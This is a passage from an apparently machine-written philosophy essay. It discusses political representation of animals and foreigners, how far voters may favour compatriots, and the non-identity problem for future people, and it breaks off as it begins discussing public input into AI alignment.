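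Motoarcă concedes that fundamental rights shouldn't depend on votes but thinks a vote is better than nothing while animals lack such rights. His side of this exchange seems stronger. People know that hens suffer in crowded sheds, and the hens stay there because nobody in power loses anything by leaving them. Someone also has to enact constitutional rights, and the ban on factory farming that Swiss voters rejected was a constitutional amendment. But Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan are right about who would fill the seats, because if a parliament friendly to farmers chose the representatives, it could give the animals' votes to the people who keep them in the sheds.

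### One herd

Counting the votes is a separate problem. If 200 dairy cows graze beside the river in a parish with 150 human voters, and each cow has a vote, the herd can outvote the human voters on every question of animal welfare. The farmer could double the herd's votes by buying 200 more cows, and a decision to keep fewer cows would leave the herd with fewer votes next time. If hens could vote too, 20,000 of them in a shed next door would outvote the cows and the people together.

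Giving each species one vote avoids this, but then a pair of herons would count for as much as the 20,000 hens. Weighting votes by stakes, as Angell and Huseby propose for people, would require an estimate of how much an hour outdoors matters to a cow and to a hen. Farmers and campaigners are unlikely to agree on one.

The animals in the field also have conflicting interests. Some drugs that rid cows of worms pass into their dung and kill the beetles that feed on it, and birds eat those beetles. A representative of the cows would vote for the drug, but a representative of all the animals in the field would first have to decide whether a beetle has interests. The philosopher Pablo Magaña Fernández, in The Irish Times' *Some people believe animals should have political representation. But which animals?*, says he would start with the higher mammals, on which most people agree, and revise the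 list as scientists learn more. He admits that predators and their prey are a hard case but points out that representing people doesn't settle their conflicts either.

These difficulties are much worse when outsiders get votes than when they get representatives. An official can argue that hens need more space without anyone deciding how many votes a hen should get. The official still has to decide which animals to speak for, but can include a doubtful species without changing the result of every vote.

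### Votes, vetoes, delays and hearings

Defenders of representation disagree about how much power a representative should have. Suppose the upstream country leaves the dam to its parliament, which approves it by 120 votes to 80, the same proportions as in the referendum. The table compares four powers that a representative of the farmers might have and shows what each could have done for foreign patients when the United States froze its aid in 2025.

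| | The dam | The aid freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 20 reserved votes | Parliament still approves it, 120 to 100 | No effect, since Congress did not vote on it |
| Veto | The dam stops | The money continues |
| Six months' delay | Farmers gain time to bargain | Clinics gain time to find other money |
| Right to be heard and answered | Ministers must say what the farms will lose | Ministers must say who will lose treatment |

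Reserved votes change the result only when a contest is close. The farmers would need 41 of them to defeat this dam, but only 11 if parliament had split 105 to 95. The advantage of reserved votes is that their holders can bargain, offering support on one bill in return for help on another. This makes the votes most useful to foreigners, who can tell their delegates which bargains to accept.

A veto protects outsiders best when a majority wants to do something new to them, but it does not help those whom existing arrangements already harm. A representative of Swiss hens could have vetoed a law that made their sheds smaller, but could not have forced voters to make the sheds larger. A veto also gives the final say to one person. Voters cannot easily remove that person, and neither can those represented if they are animals or the unborn.

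Delay leaves the final decision with the voters. It works when a majority may change its mind, as the Athenians did about Mytilene, but a majority that still wants the same thing after the delay can go ahead with it.

A right to be heard is the easiest of the four to grant and to ignore. It is more useful if the government has to reply. Britain's Animal Sentience Committee, created in 2022, can demand answers from the minister about how a policy affects animals. Rose counts a government's duty to justify in writing any departure from a recommendation as hard power, along with a temporary veto and the right to go to court, because the duty stops the government from ignoring the representative.

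For animals and people not yet born, the best combination is probably a power to delay and a right to a written answer. Together they force a majority to consider the harm before causing it, and they limit the damage a bad or captured representative can do. For the farmers below the dam, they are a weak substitute for reserved votes or an enforceable treaty. Any of these powers can lapse if parliament leaves the post empty, as Israel's did, so the law creating the office should set a deadline for filling it and name who makes the appointment if parliament misses it.

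## How far voters may favour their fellow citizens

A representative of the farmers below the dam can make the upstream parliament listen, but its members may answer that voters elected them to look after their own people. Most people see some appeal in this answer, but it can mean at least three things, and someone who defends one may end up relying on another.

- Help first: when a country has money or effort to spare, its own citizens may receive it before foreigners do.
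- Extra weight: when a policy benefits citizens at a cost to foreigners, voters may count a citizen's gain for more than an equal foreign loss.
- Licence to harm: citizens may injure foreigners in ways that would otherwise be wrong, because citizens benefit.

Family life has rough equivalents. Almost everyone thinks a mother may feed her own son before a stranger's. Letting him practise the trumpet is probably also fine, even if it bothers the neighbours a little more than it pleases him. But hardly anyone thinks she may steal the neighbours' food for him.

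### One policy in three versions

Suppose a policy gives each of a country's 10 million citizens 100 dollars and costs 50,000 foreigners 30,000 dollars each. The citizens gain 1 billion dollars in total and the foreigners lose 1.5 billion. Impartial voters would reject it. Voters who favour their fellow citizens could accept it only if they gave a citizen's dollar more than 1.5 times the weight of a foreigner's. The citizens also couldn't fully compensate the foreigners and still come out ahead, because that would cost each citizen 150 dollars.

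Adding up dollars makes the policy look better than it is, because losing 30,000 dollars can ruin someone's life, while gaining 100 hardly changes it. Economists often allow for this by assuming that the same percentage change in income matters equally to rich and poor. On that assumption, if everyone involved starts with an income of 40,000 dollars, citizens would have to count about 2.8 times as much as foreigners for the policy to pass.

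The claim that could justify the policy depends on how the foreigners lose their money. In one version, the government stops paying for irrigation abroad and returns the billion dollars to its taxpayers. Help first is enough to defend that, if anything is. In another, the government builds a port that draws ships away from a foreign one, and the dockers and traders there lose business. This involves no aid, so a supporter needs extra weight. In a third, factories save the cost of treating their waste by letting it poison wells across the border, and only a licence to harm could justify that.

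At a weight of 1.6, the citizens' gains come to 1.6 billion and exceed the losses, so extra weight would seem to justify the wells too. But if the weight applies to everything, a government could kill 100 foreigners to save 63 citizens. Few people who put their own country first would accept this, so they must think that some foreign losses shouldn't be weighed against citizens' gains at all.

### Where duties to compatriots might come from

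A special obligation is a duty to some people but not to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* includes fellow citizens among the usual cases, along with friends, family and people to whom one has made promises. Philosophers disagree about why we have special obligations to fellow citizens, and their reasons have different consequences for people whom no state protects.

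David Miller bases the duty on shared nationality. He thinks a group can create special duties if belonging to it is valuable in itself, if the group isn't inherently unjust, and if the duties are part of what makes it that kind of group. Two people who never go to any trouble for each other aren't friends, and he thinks something similar is true of a nation. But he holds that partiality is reasonable only alongside duties of global justice, which include respect for basic rights. The Rohingya might well count as a nation on this view, but then the people with special duties to each Rohingya would be other Rohingya, most of whom are just as poor and powerless.

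Samuel Scheffler argues more generally that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means seeing it as a reason to do things for the other person. He also takes seriously the objection that such duties can make inequality worse. When members of a rich group take on duties to one another, each gains a further advantage over poor people outside it. Scheffler thinks neither special duties nor equality can be reduced to the other, so people have to live with the conflict. A stateless person suffers doubly, because she lacks the benefits of membership and other people put their fellow members ahead of her.

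Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel appeal to the state's power instead. Blake argued in 2001 that a state coerces its citizens through its laws on tax, property and contracts, and must be able to justify those laws even to the citizens who do worst under them. He thinks the state must therefore consider how far the poor fall behind the rich. Foreigners don't live under those laws, so the state owes them only the conditions for a decent, independent life. Nagel added in 2005 that a state also acts in its citizens' name, which makes them responsible for the inequalities it creates. He denied that border controls give foreigners the same claim, because a state doesn't ask the people it turns away to accept its laws as their own. On these views, a refugee in a camp has a stronger claim on the poor country that houses her than on a rich one that kept her out.

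Both men defend greater equality at home and a minimum abroad. Neither argument makes it more acceptable to poison a foreigner's well.

### Why the law sometimes favours foreigners

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, points out that states must often treat foreigners better than their own people. His examples come from customary international law. A government may conscript its citizens, even those living abroad, but generally may not conscript foreigners. It may take a citizen's ship for public use if it pays for it, but ordinarily may not take a foreign ship. American law capped the liability of nuclear operators at 560 million dollars, but the cap would not have limited Canadian claims if a reactor in Detroit had melted down and polluted Canada. A state may dam a river that lies wholly within its territory even if this harms its own people downstream,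 but may not harm foreigners by damming a river that crosses the border.

These rules are hard to explain if shared citizenship simply strengthens every duty, because poisoning a compatriot's air would then be worse than poisoning a foreigner's. A better explanation is that a country resembles a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits, while outsiders have no claim to either. Goodin replies that such a club would have to admit foreign workers who pay in more than they take out and expel people with severe disabilities who will never pay their way, and hardly anyone accepts expelling them.

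Goodin's own explanation starts with a crowded beach. Everyone there has a duty to save a drowning swimmer, but if they all swam out they would get in each other's way, so they appoint a lifeguard. Her special duty is everyone's general duty, assigned to one person. Goodin thinks that states' special duties to their citizens arise in the same way, and that borders are a way to make sure everyone has a protector.

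Goodin's view has its most demanding consequences for the stateless. If a hospital admits a patient and forgets to assign a doctor, every doctor there becomes responsible for him. In the same way, a refugee becomes the responsibility of all states together, although no particular state has to take her in. Goodin adds that it is wrong for any state to press its own citizens' claims strongly at the expense of people who have no advocate. He would also move resources to states that have too little to look after their people. He concludes that in the present world, giving priority to compatriots is often, and perhaps ordinarily, wrong.

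Miller objected that a sensible scheme would hardly make the badly off responsible for one another. Goodin answers that this is a fault of existing borders, and that his model explains why it is a fault. His account seems cold as a description of friendship or parenthood, but it fits citizens better, since most of them will never meet.

### Partiality and the duty not to harm

Thomas Pogge, a philosopher who writes on world poverty, accepts that people may help their fellow citizens first. He argues that special ties can add to what we owe some people but cannot subtract from what we owe everyone else. For example, a father may pay for his daughter's tennis lessons but may not bribe the umpire. If special ties could reduce what we owe others, the members of any group could escape their duties to outsiders by swearing loyalty to one another, and two neighbours could make it acceptable to rob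 a third.

If Pogge is right, a government may often favour its citizens when it hands out benefits, but it must take as much care not to wrong foreigners as not to wrong its own people. Goodin's examples suggest that international law, as written, is already at least this strict. Nothing in Miller, Scheffler, Blake or Nagel supports allowing governments to harm foreigners either, so the serious disagreement is about what counts as harm. Pogge thinks rich countries do a great deal of harm that they describe as a failure to help.

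### What counts as harm

A policy harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and the difficulty is deciding what would otherwise have happened. Goodin touches on this in a footnote. Whether a fair trial for a foreigner is a benefit or only the absence of an injury depends on how well off he would have been if the state had never intervened.

Trade rules are Pogge's main example. Rich countries had most of the influence over these rules, so they could keep tariffs and farm subsidies that shut out poorer producers. The wider international system also lets whoever seizes power in a country sell its oil and borrow in its name, which rewards coups and leaves the population with the debt. Critics such as the philosopher Mathias Risse reply that the poor have gained a lot under this system. The share of humanity in extreme poverty has fallen by about three quarters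 since 1990. Pogge instead compares the present with what other feasible rules would have produced. That is a fair baseline, because a slaveholder who feeds his slaves better every year still harms them. But Pogge then has to show that better rules would have left far fewer people poor, and that depends in large part on how well poor countries govern themselves.

The baseline is less of a problem for emissions, because a country that helps to flood another's coast is harming it, not just failing to help it. Governments usually argue that their share is small, but 1 per cent of the blame for 10,000 heatwave deaths is still 100 deaths.

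To argue against closed borders, the philosopher Michael Huemer imagined a hungry man, Marvin, on his way to a market where he could buy food. Sam has no duty to feed Marvin, but he blocks the road by force, and Marvin starves. Huemer argued in 2010 that Sam has harmed Marvin, and that a state does much the same when it keeps out a migrant whom an employer is willing to hire. A defender of border control would answer that the market belongs to Sam's community, which may choose who trades there. Whether Sam harmed Marvin depends on whether he had any right to close the road, so the idea of harm can't settle the matter by itself.

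Withdrawing aid can harm people who relied on it, although Marco Rubio argued after the American cuts of 2025 that it is only a failure to help. Under the common law, a passer-by usually has no duty to pull a stranger out of a river, but someone who starts a rescue must not leave the swimmer worse off by abandoning it halfway. The American bishops' conference, the USCCB (2025), took a similar line when it prayed that the government would "keep its prior commitments". A patient whose government would have bought HIV drugs had America not promised them can say that the sudden withdrawal harmed her. Her complaint is stronger than that of an equally ill patient who would have had no drugs without the promise.

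### Vance and Pope Francis on the order of love

In late January 2025 J. D. Vance, the American vice president and a Catholic, said in a Fox News discussion of immigration that you love your family, then your neighbour, your community and your fellow citizens, and "after that, you can focus and prioritize the rest of the world". He also said that this didn't mean hating foreigners, according to Word on Fire (2025), a Catholic organisation that welcomed his remarks. The British former minister Rory Stewart called the remarks "less Christian and more pagan tribal". The Church Times reports that Vance told him to look up *ordo amoris*, Latin for the order of love, and asked whether Stewart really thought he owed a distant stranger what he owed his own children.

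In his *Letter of the Holy Father Francis to the Bishops* (10 February 2025), Pope Francis replied that Christian love "is not a concentric expansion of interests". He pointed to the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a man stops to help an injured traveller from a hostile people. He accepted that a nation may defend itself against violent criminals and regulate migration, but not through "the privilege of some and the sacrifice of others".

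Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian behind much of the Catholic teaching on this, agrees with each of them in part. In *Whether we ought to do good to those*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, he argues that we should do most for the people nearest to us, in the matters that connect us to them, so fellow citizens come first in civic affairs. But a stranger in extreme need can come before one's own father, and when one person is closer and the other needier, he thinks no general rule can decide. He also says that, except in an emergency, a man who holds other people's goods should return them before he does good to his own circle. This is close to Pogge's point.

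So Vance had good authority for helping fellow citizens first, but not for making foreigners wait until every citizen is content. The Jesuit magazine America objected that he was limiting love rather than ordering it. His question about children also does little to defend mass deportation, which takes homes and jobs from people who already have them. Justifying it requires at least giving citizens' interests extra weight, and also a licence to harm where a deported person faces danger. Pope Francis saw this more clearly, but his letter gives governments little guidance on dividing a limited budget.

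Vance made a different argument in his book *Communion*, published in June 2026. The National Catholic Reporter (2026) quotes him as saying that a Christian politician must preserve "the very social cohesion that makes charity and generosity possible", and that large-scale immigration wears it away. His argument is close to Song's view of solidarity, and researchers can test it. If it is true, it supports limiting new arrivals better than it supports removing people who have lived in a place for decades.

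### How much people favour their compatriots

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, asked about 64,000 people in 60 countries to divide an imaginary 1,000 dollars between someone from their own country and someone from anywhere in the world, with the same standard of living. The foreigner got 375 dollars on average. Under the researchers' formula, a split of 625 to 375 means that a compatriot counts about 1.67 times as much as a foreigner.

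That is above 1.5, but it doesn't show that the average person would approve the policy that costs 50,000 foreigners 30,000 dollars each. The formula assumes that extra money matters less to people who have more, and on that assumption the policy needs a weight of 2.8. The formula also treats the gift as all the money the two people have. If each of them already had 40,000 dollars, the same split would imply a weight barely above 1. And because the question was about sharing out a gift, the answers mainly measure how people give help and are weak evidence of whether they would impose a loss.

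People also differed widely around this average. Across all the survey's questions, which included choices between friends and strangers, half of the divisions were equal and 15 per cent gave everything to the closer person. Asking people to do what was morally right changed the results by less than one percentage point, which suggests that many of those who favour their own think it is right to do so. People with more experience of democracy were more even-handed, though this result disappears unless the researchers correct apparently reversed answers.

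*Cosmopolitan morality trades off in-group for the world, separating benefits and protection* (Bai, Gauri and Fiske, 2021) measured attitudes to helping and harming separately among 5,772 people in eight countries. Forty-six per cent leaned towards treating foreigners and citizens alike when sharing benefits, with Americans the least willing, and 95 per cent did when protecting people from harm. The gap seems to show that people accept helping fellow citizens first but not harming foreigners, though the questions weren't equally demanding. To agree with one statement about benefits, people had to accept a lower standard of living for the sake of global equality. To agree with one about harm, they only had to say that it is as bad when their own army accidentally kills foreign civilians as when a foreign army kills theirs, which required no sacrifice. Still, people who scored higher on the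 harm scale were also more likely to support cutting their country's carbon emissions.

Experiments in which people play against each other also show modest favouritism. In a study of 42 countries, players sent more money to partners from their own country, and the British Psychological Society reports that the difference was statistically significant in 39 of them. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* reanalysed data from the study's 18,411 players and found that only 48 per cent cooperated more with compatriots, while 32 per cent cooperated more with outsiders and 20 per cent cooperated equally with both. Some of that variation must be noise, since each player made only a dozen decisions. A University of Cologne study of 6,182 people in 25 nations found that people were more generous to foreigners whose culture resembled their own. If voters behave the same way, they will give foreigners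 from unfamiliar cultures less weight than the average suggests.

### What would settle the disagreement

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Better evidence on how poor countries would have fared under other trade rules would strengthen or weaken Pogge's case. Counts of deaths after the aid cuts would show how much people had relied on the aid. Goodin's defence of borders depends on whether many people are left without a protector when each state looks after its own citizens, and many plainly are.

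People who care only about their own country can also have a reason to oppose the policy. Suppose two countries of 10 million people adopt it at each other's expense. Each gains 1 billion dollars and loses 1.5 billion, leaving its citizens 50 dollars poorer on average. Derek Parfit pointed out in 1979 that when everyone puts their own people first, everyone's own people can end up worse off. Both countries therefore have a reason to sign a treaty against such policies. This argument fails if one country is too weak to retaliate, and it doesn't apply to people who have no state to sign for them.

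A survey can't show how much extra weight voters ought to give their fellow citizens' interests, any more than a survey of Athenians could have shown that slavery was right. Evidence also won't show whether shared nationality is valuable in itself, or what Marvin was entitled to before Sam blocked the road. But many decisions don't require an exact weight. The upstream voters can't defend taking the farmers' water by saying that they should help their own people first, because the water isn't theirs to give. Once the dam is running on terms that leave the farmers enough water, the voters may sell its cheap electricity to their own people first.

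## Whether decisions can harm people who do not yet exist

The farmers below the dam can compare their lives with the lives they would have had if the river had kept flowing, but someone born beside the river eighty years later usually can't, because without the dam her parents would probably never have had her. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. When a policy changes who will be born, it seems to make none of the people born as a result worse off, however badly it affects their lives.

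The fact that people don't exist yet doesn't by itself mean a decision can't harm them. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit (1984) imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. If he had buried the glass, the same child would have walked through unhurt. He concludes that he has harmed the child, and that distance in time is no better an excuse than distance in space. He also rejects the common practice in economics of giving harms less weight the further in the future they are. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

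### Why a different policy produces different people

Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm. Parfit concludes that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would never have existed, though they might have had a different child. He quotes a woman who liked to wonder who she would have been if her parents had married other people, and points out that she would not have existed.

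A large policy changes where people live and work, which affects whom they meet and when they have children. Those children have children of their own, so the share of the population that owes its existence to the policy keeps growing. Parfit thinks that after a century or two, that share would include everyone in the community. He asks how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

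In Parfit's main example, a community must choose whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. Suppose that in the later period, 100 million people live at welfare level 60 under conservation, and a different 100 million live at level 40 under depletion. A life below zero is not worth living. Total welfare in that period is 6 billion units under conservation and 4 billion under depletion, a difference of 2 billion.

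No one seems to have lost those 2 billion units. A woman who lives at level 40 has a life well worth living, and under conservation she would not have existed. The people who would have lived at 60 never exist, so they lose nothing. The generation that chose depletion gained from it. If a choice can be wrong only when it is worse for someone, this choice was not wrong.

Courts have faced the same problem in "wrongful life" lawsuits, in which a child with a serious genetic disorder sues the doctors who failed to warn the parents of the risk. If the doctors had warned them, the parents would have had a different child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, most courts have rejected these claims because the child cannot show that the negligence left it worse off.

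### Worse, but not for anyone

Most philosophers think that depletion is wrong, so they must reject some step of the argument. Parfit rejects the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone. He proposes that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. On this view, depletion is worse by 20 points per person, even though different people would live under each choice.

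The principle is plausible, but it applies only when the same number of people would exist either way. If 160 million people lived at level 40 under depletion, their total welfare would be 6.4 billion units, more than the 6 billion under conservation. Anyone who judges outcomes by total welfare must then favour depletion. They must also accept the repugnant conclusion, as Tännsjö does, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with very good lives. Judging by average welfare avoids this conclusion, but it implies that a couple should not have a very happy child if everyone already alive is happier still.

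A compromise is to subtract a critical level, such as 20, from each person's welfare before adding up the total. Conservation then scores 4 billion and depletion, even with 160 million people, 3.2 billion. But by this measure, adding 100 people at level 10 lowers the total by 1,000, while adding ten people in misery at minus 50 lowers it by only 700. Arrhenius named this result the sadistic conclusion. Parfit hoped that someone would find a theory that avoided all these results, but his 2017 paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, still offered only part of one.

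The impersonal reply also has a political drawback. In *Risking Future Generations* (2018), Rahul Kumar observes that people usually give the duties they owe to one another priority over other considerations. If voters owe their neighbours a living but have only an impersonal duty to make the future better overall, they have an easy reason to put today's jobs ahead of the climate.

### Harm without being made worse off

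Several philosophers keep the idea that a wrong needs a victim and change the definition of harm. Elizabeth Harman counts an act as harming a person if it causes them pain, disease, disability or early death, whether or not they would otherwise have been better off. In Seana Shiffrin's example, someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head, which harms you even if you end up richer. By Harman's definition, depletion harms the people at level 40 if the shortages make them ill. Harman adds that the good things in their lives don't excuse the harm, since conservation would have given other people similar goods without the harm.

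Every life includes some pain, so under this broad definition the people at level 60 are harmed too, and so is every child that parents choose to have. The definition also blurs the difference between a surgeon who opens a patient's chest to save her life and someone who does so for no reason.

Threshold accounts are more selective: a policy harms people only if it leaves them below some decent level. If that level is 50, depletion harms all 100 million people by 10 points each. If it is 30, depletion harms nobody. At either level, a policy that leaves people at 60 harms nobody, even if others could have lived at 90 instead.

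Partly for this reason, the philosopher Axel Gosseries separates justice from harm. He thinks a generation can act unjustly, by taking more than its fair share of resources, without harming anyone. Unruh (2024), in *On Axel Gosseries's What Is Intergenerational Justice?*, defends the threshold account against him. She argues that its supporters could count anything above the threshold as a benefit and then ask whether generations share the benefits fairly. She also compares two risky energy policies, one that would hurt people within this century and one that would hurt only people in later centuries. If Gosseries is right, both are unjust, but only the first also does harm. People in the distant future would then count for less, and voters would have a new justification for the discounting that Parfit rejected.

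James Woodward argues that an act can violate a person's rights without making that person worse off. Suppose an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life but still violated his right to equal treatment. Depletion might likewise violate the rights of the people at level 40, such as a right to a fair share of the earth's resources, even though they are glad it happened.

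Parfit replied that people who are glad to be alive would waive such a right, much as we assume an unconscious patient would agree to an urgent operation. The analogy is weaker than it looks because the surgeon acts to help the patient, while the generation that chose depletion acted to help itself.

Another objection to appealing to rights comes from a pair of cases about slavery. In Gregory Kavka's example, a couple accepts $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child's life is still worth living, and without the deal the couple would have had a different child or none. A right not to be born a slave explains what the couple did wrong. But it also seems to condemn enslaved parents who have a child knowing it will be a slave, and hardly anyone blames them. Only the paid couple exploited their child, so exploitation may explain the difference better than rights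 do.

### Wrongs to a kind of person

Kumar starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that we wrong people when we treat them in ways we could not justify to them. Scanlon's test is whether our conduct follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Kumar's example is a driver who speeds past a parent and a small child. The driver wrongs both by putting them at risk, even though he hits neither. We can tell this knowing only that people were in the street.

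In Parfit's case of the risky policy, a community buries nuclear waste where it will be safe for centuries, and an earthquake later releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about the age of 40. Kumar thinks anyone who lives at that time has reason to object to the community taking such a risk for a modest gain, even though nobody knew who those people would be. On his view, the community wrongs anyone who is later born into that position, even though she would not have existed under the safer policy and even if she is glad to be alive.

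Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, objects that a person may have reasons very different from those of her type. In her example, a health service can fund one of two treatments for a painful disease, and each works only for patients with certain medical characteristics. The more expensive treatment relieves more pain. A patient whom only the cheaper one can help wants the service to fund that one. It would be strange to tell her that funding it wrongs her because "future patients" would have done better under the more expensive treatment.

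The case changes if nobody knows in advance which treatment would suit which patient. The worse treatment is then a bad bet for every patient, because any of them might be one whom the better treatment would have helped. Kumar might argue that depletion is likewise a bad bet for each future person. Martin answers that the patients exist whatever the service decides, whereas no one could have existed in both the depleted world and the conserved one. This seems a strong objection to the claim that depletion wrongs particular people. It is a weaker objection to Kumar's other charge, that a community shows disregard for whoever comes next when it runs such risks for a small gain.

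Melinda Roberts defends comparing people's chances even in the case of depletion. Before the decision, any particular person had only a tiny chance of being born under either policy. If that chance was one in a trillion under each, her expected welfare was 60 trillionths of a unit under conservation and 40 trillionths under depletion, so depletion was worse for her. But only people who were born can complain about their odds, and they would almost certainly not have been born under conservation.

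### Accepting the conclusion

David Boonin accepts that depletion is not wrong, provided that it makes nobody worse off and the lives it leads to are worth living. He attributes the feeling that it is wrong to habit. When we see people living badly because of what someone did, that person has almost always made them worse off, so we react the same way even when nobody has been made worse off.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers have kept the distinction clearly in mind since Parfit drew it, and that most still think depletion is wrong. Boonin's view also implies that it would make no difference if the later generations lived at level 1 instead of 40. Still, few real policies would escape all criticism, because most policies that ruin the distant future also hurt someone sooner.

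One might instead deny that different choices produce different people. Wolf argues in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?* that our idea of identity is too vague to rule out that the same child could be born healthy or impaired. This is easier to believe when a couple delays conception by a few weeks than when two policies lead to populations with different parents and grandparents.

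### Who counts as affected

Tännsjö divides future people into three groups. Necessary people will exist whatever we decide, actual people will exist because of what we decide, and merely possible people would have existed if we had decided otherwise. If a decision affects only those it could make better or worse off, the all-affected principle gives only necessary people a claim to a say, and a few generations after a major decision there are hardly any of them. The 100 million people at level 40 would then have no claim to a say in the policy that shaped their lives.

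Arrhenius would ask whether the possible outcomes differ in value for a person. For someone who exists in only one of them, that depends on whether living can be better for her than never having lived, and Parfit thinks either answer is defensible. If living can't be better for her, she has no stake. If it can, she has a stake of 40 in depletion, and a delegate who faithfully served her interests would have to vote for depletion.

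If everyone who could possibly be affected gets a vote, the people who would have lived at 60 get one too. With equal votes, the two groups tie at 100 million each. With votes in proportion to stakes, conservation wins by 6 billion to 4 billion. Weighting the votes gives the right answer here, but only by counting people who may never exist. Every possible policy would add its own population, so most of the electorate would be people who will never be born.

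Some of Tännsjö's colleagues told him that future people, whoever they are, share an interest in our not leaving nuclear waste where it can reach them. He answered that none of them has that interest individually, because each owes her existence to what we did with the waste. In *Non-identity*, the political scientist Rose (2019) points out that governments rarely consider individual interests. They think of citizens in general terms, as people who need clean water or a pension, and a representative of the future can think of future people in the same way. Rose also objects that the non-identity argument would excuse whatever has already happened, since everyone now alive owes their existence to it.

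Rose is right about how representation works, and this shows that an office for future generations can do its job. But the all-affected principle also requires that future people have a claim to be represented, which Rose's point doesn't establish. Lawrence and Reder (2025), for example, draw on that principle to support proxies for future generations in international politics. Whether the principle supports such proxies depends on which reply to the non-identity problem is correct.

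| Reply | Does depletion wrong the people at level 40? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's impersonal principle | No | A duty of present voters, owed to nobody in particular |
| Harman's account of harm | Yes, if it makes them suffer | A claim to be spared the suffering |
| Threshold of decency | Yes, if the threshold is above 40 | A claim to a decent minimum |
| Woodward's rights | Yes, unless they would waive the right | A limit on what voters may choose |
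| Kumar's standpoints | Yes, as people who live later | A claim to have the policy justified to people in their position |
| Boonin's acceptance | No | Nothing, unless the policy also hurts someone else |

Only Kumar's reply comes close to supporting a say for future people. If voters must be able to justify a policy to whoever lives in 2300, a spokesperson can demand that justification now, without knowing who those people will be or what they would have voted for. Lagerspetz would still object that nobody in 2300 chose the spokesperson. A claim to a decent minimum or to be spared suffering doesn't need a spokesperson, since a constitutional rule could protect it. Under Parfit's principle, an official would have nobody to speak for but could still remind voters of their duty. If Parfit is right, that duty can be as demanding as anything voters owe to the living.

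### People whom the problem spares

The non-identity problem doesn't arise for people who are already alive. A girl born in 2026 will be about 74 in 2100, and if decisions made now make the climate worse by then, they will have left her worse off. The problem also doesn't arise for children whose conception a policy doesn't affect, like the child cut by the glass in Parfit's example. There may be many such children in the years just after a decision.

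Corvino (2025), in *The Burden-Sharing Implications of the Fixed-Identity Argument in Climate Ethics*, argues that concern for people whose identity is already fixed is enough to justify the same climate targets. But relying on this concern changes the argument about who should pay. Defenders of the ordinary account of harm can no longer ask polluters to compensate distant victims, and must instead ask how to divide the cost fairly.

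Because generations overlap, duties to living people may also protect people who do not yet exist. Today's children will have duties to their own children, and today's adults fail them if they leave them unable to meet those duties. Gheaus and Meijers (2025), in *Injustice without Victims or Arguments from Generational Overlap?*, argue that this kind of reasoning justifies more than Gosseries allows, and they prefer it to his idea of injustice that harms nobody. It works well for damage that builds up gradually, but less well for waste that stays safe for 300 years and then leaks, because until then each generation can pass the waste on without harming the next.

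The problem also matters for old injustices. A woman born in exile to parents whom the US Navy had moved from Bikini as children would almost certainly not exist if the Navy had left the islanders alone, so she can't say that the removal made her worse off. But she was already alive when the tribunal made its awards to the Marshall Islanders, and the United States has left most of that money unpaid. She would have been better off if it had paid promptly, and she can complain of that without any theory about people who might not have existed. She can also claim whatever land or compensation her grandparents were owed and would have left to her.

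### Animals bred for use and AI systems built to a design

If Swiss voters had passed the 2022 initiative, chickens would have had more space and time outdoors, but they would have been different chickens, and probably fewer. A chicken kept for meat lives only a few weeks, and farmers would have had up to 25 years to adapt. People who defend eating meat sometimes say that farm animals owe their lives to those who eat them, which is an everyday form of the non-identity argument.

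If life in a crowded shed is worse than no life at all, the defence fails, because almost everyone agrees it is wrong to create a being whose life is that bad. If the hen's life is just worth living, the defence is no stronger than it is for Kavka's couple, who also created someone for money on terms that were bad for the child. Anyone who condemns the couple but not the farmer must identify a relevant difference, such as that a child has a right not to be owned and a hen doesn't. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) offers a view that doesn't depend on rights. On this view, the suffering in a life is a reason not to create it, while the happiness in it can make creating it permissible but never required. A farmer therefore can't dismiss a hen's suffering just because her life is worth living on the whole.

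The non-identity problem doesn't apply to much of what happens to farm animals. Deciding how many birds to keep in a shed today makes the birds already there better or worse off, so the case for a law on space, light or slaughter doesn't depend on solving the problem. The case for a law on breeding does, because choosing a breed that grows so fast that its legs fail determines which birds will exist.

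The same division would apply to AI systems if any of them had interests, which is disputed. A developer whose design gave a system a poor existence could say that any other design would have produced a different system. For people, whether such a claim is true usually depends on whether the same egg and sperm would have been involved. There is no agreed test for a system that a developer trains in stages and keeps altering, so a change in training might either replace the system or improve its condition. Wolf's looser idea of identity may suit such a system better than it suits a child.

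A developer could also make a system that is content with its work. Parfit's reply about waived rights would then be much weaker, because the developer would have chosen the attitude that excuses them. Once a system with interests was running, its operator could make that same system better or worse off.

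## Whose say counts when an AI is aligned by public input

The people who train an AI model decide what it will refuse to do and how it will handle political arguments and conflicts between a user's wishes and someone else's interests. A public input process gives some of those choices to other people, but somebody first has to decide whom to ask, and in the dam case that decision reverses the result.

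In 2020 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued that designers cannot leave this choice to the AI. He listed three things they must settle in advance: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). An AI that worked out for itself who had standing would still need a test for it, which its designers would have supplied. The philosopher Adrià Moret draws on Baum's list in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*.

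### A company's employees

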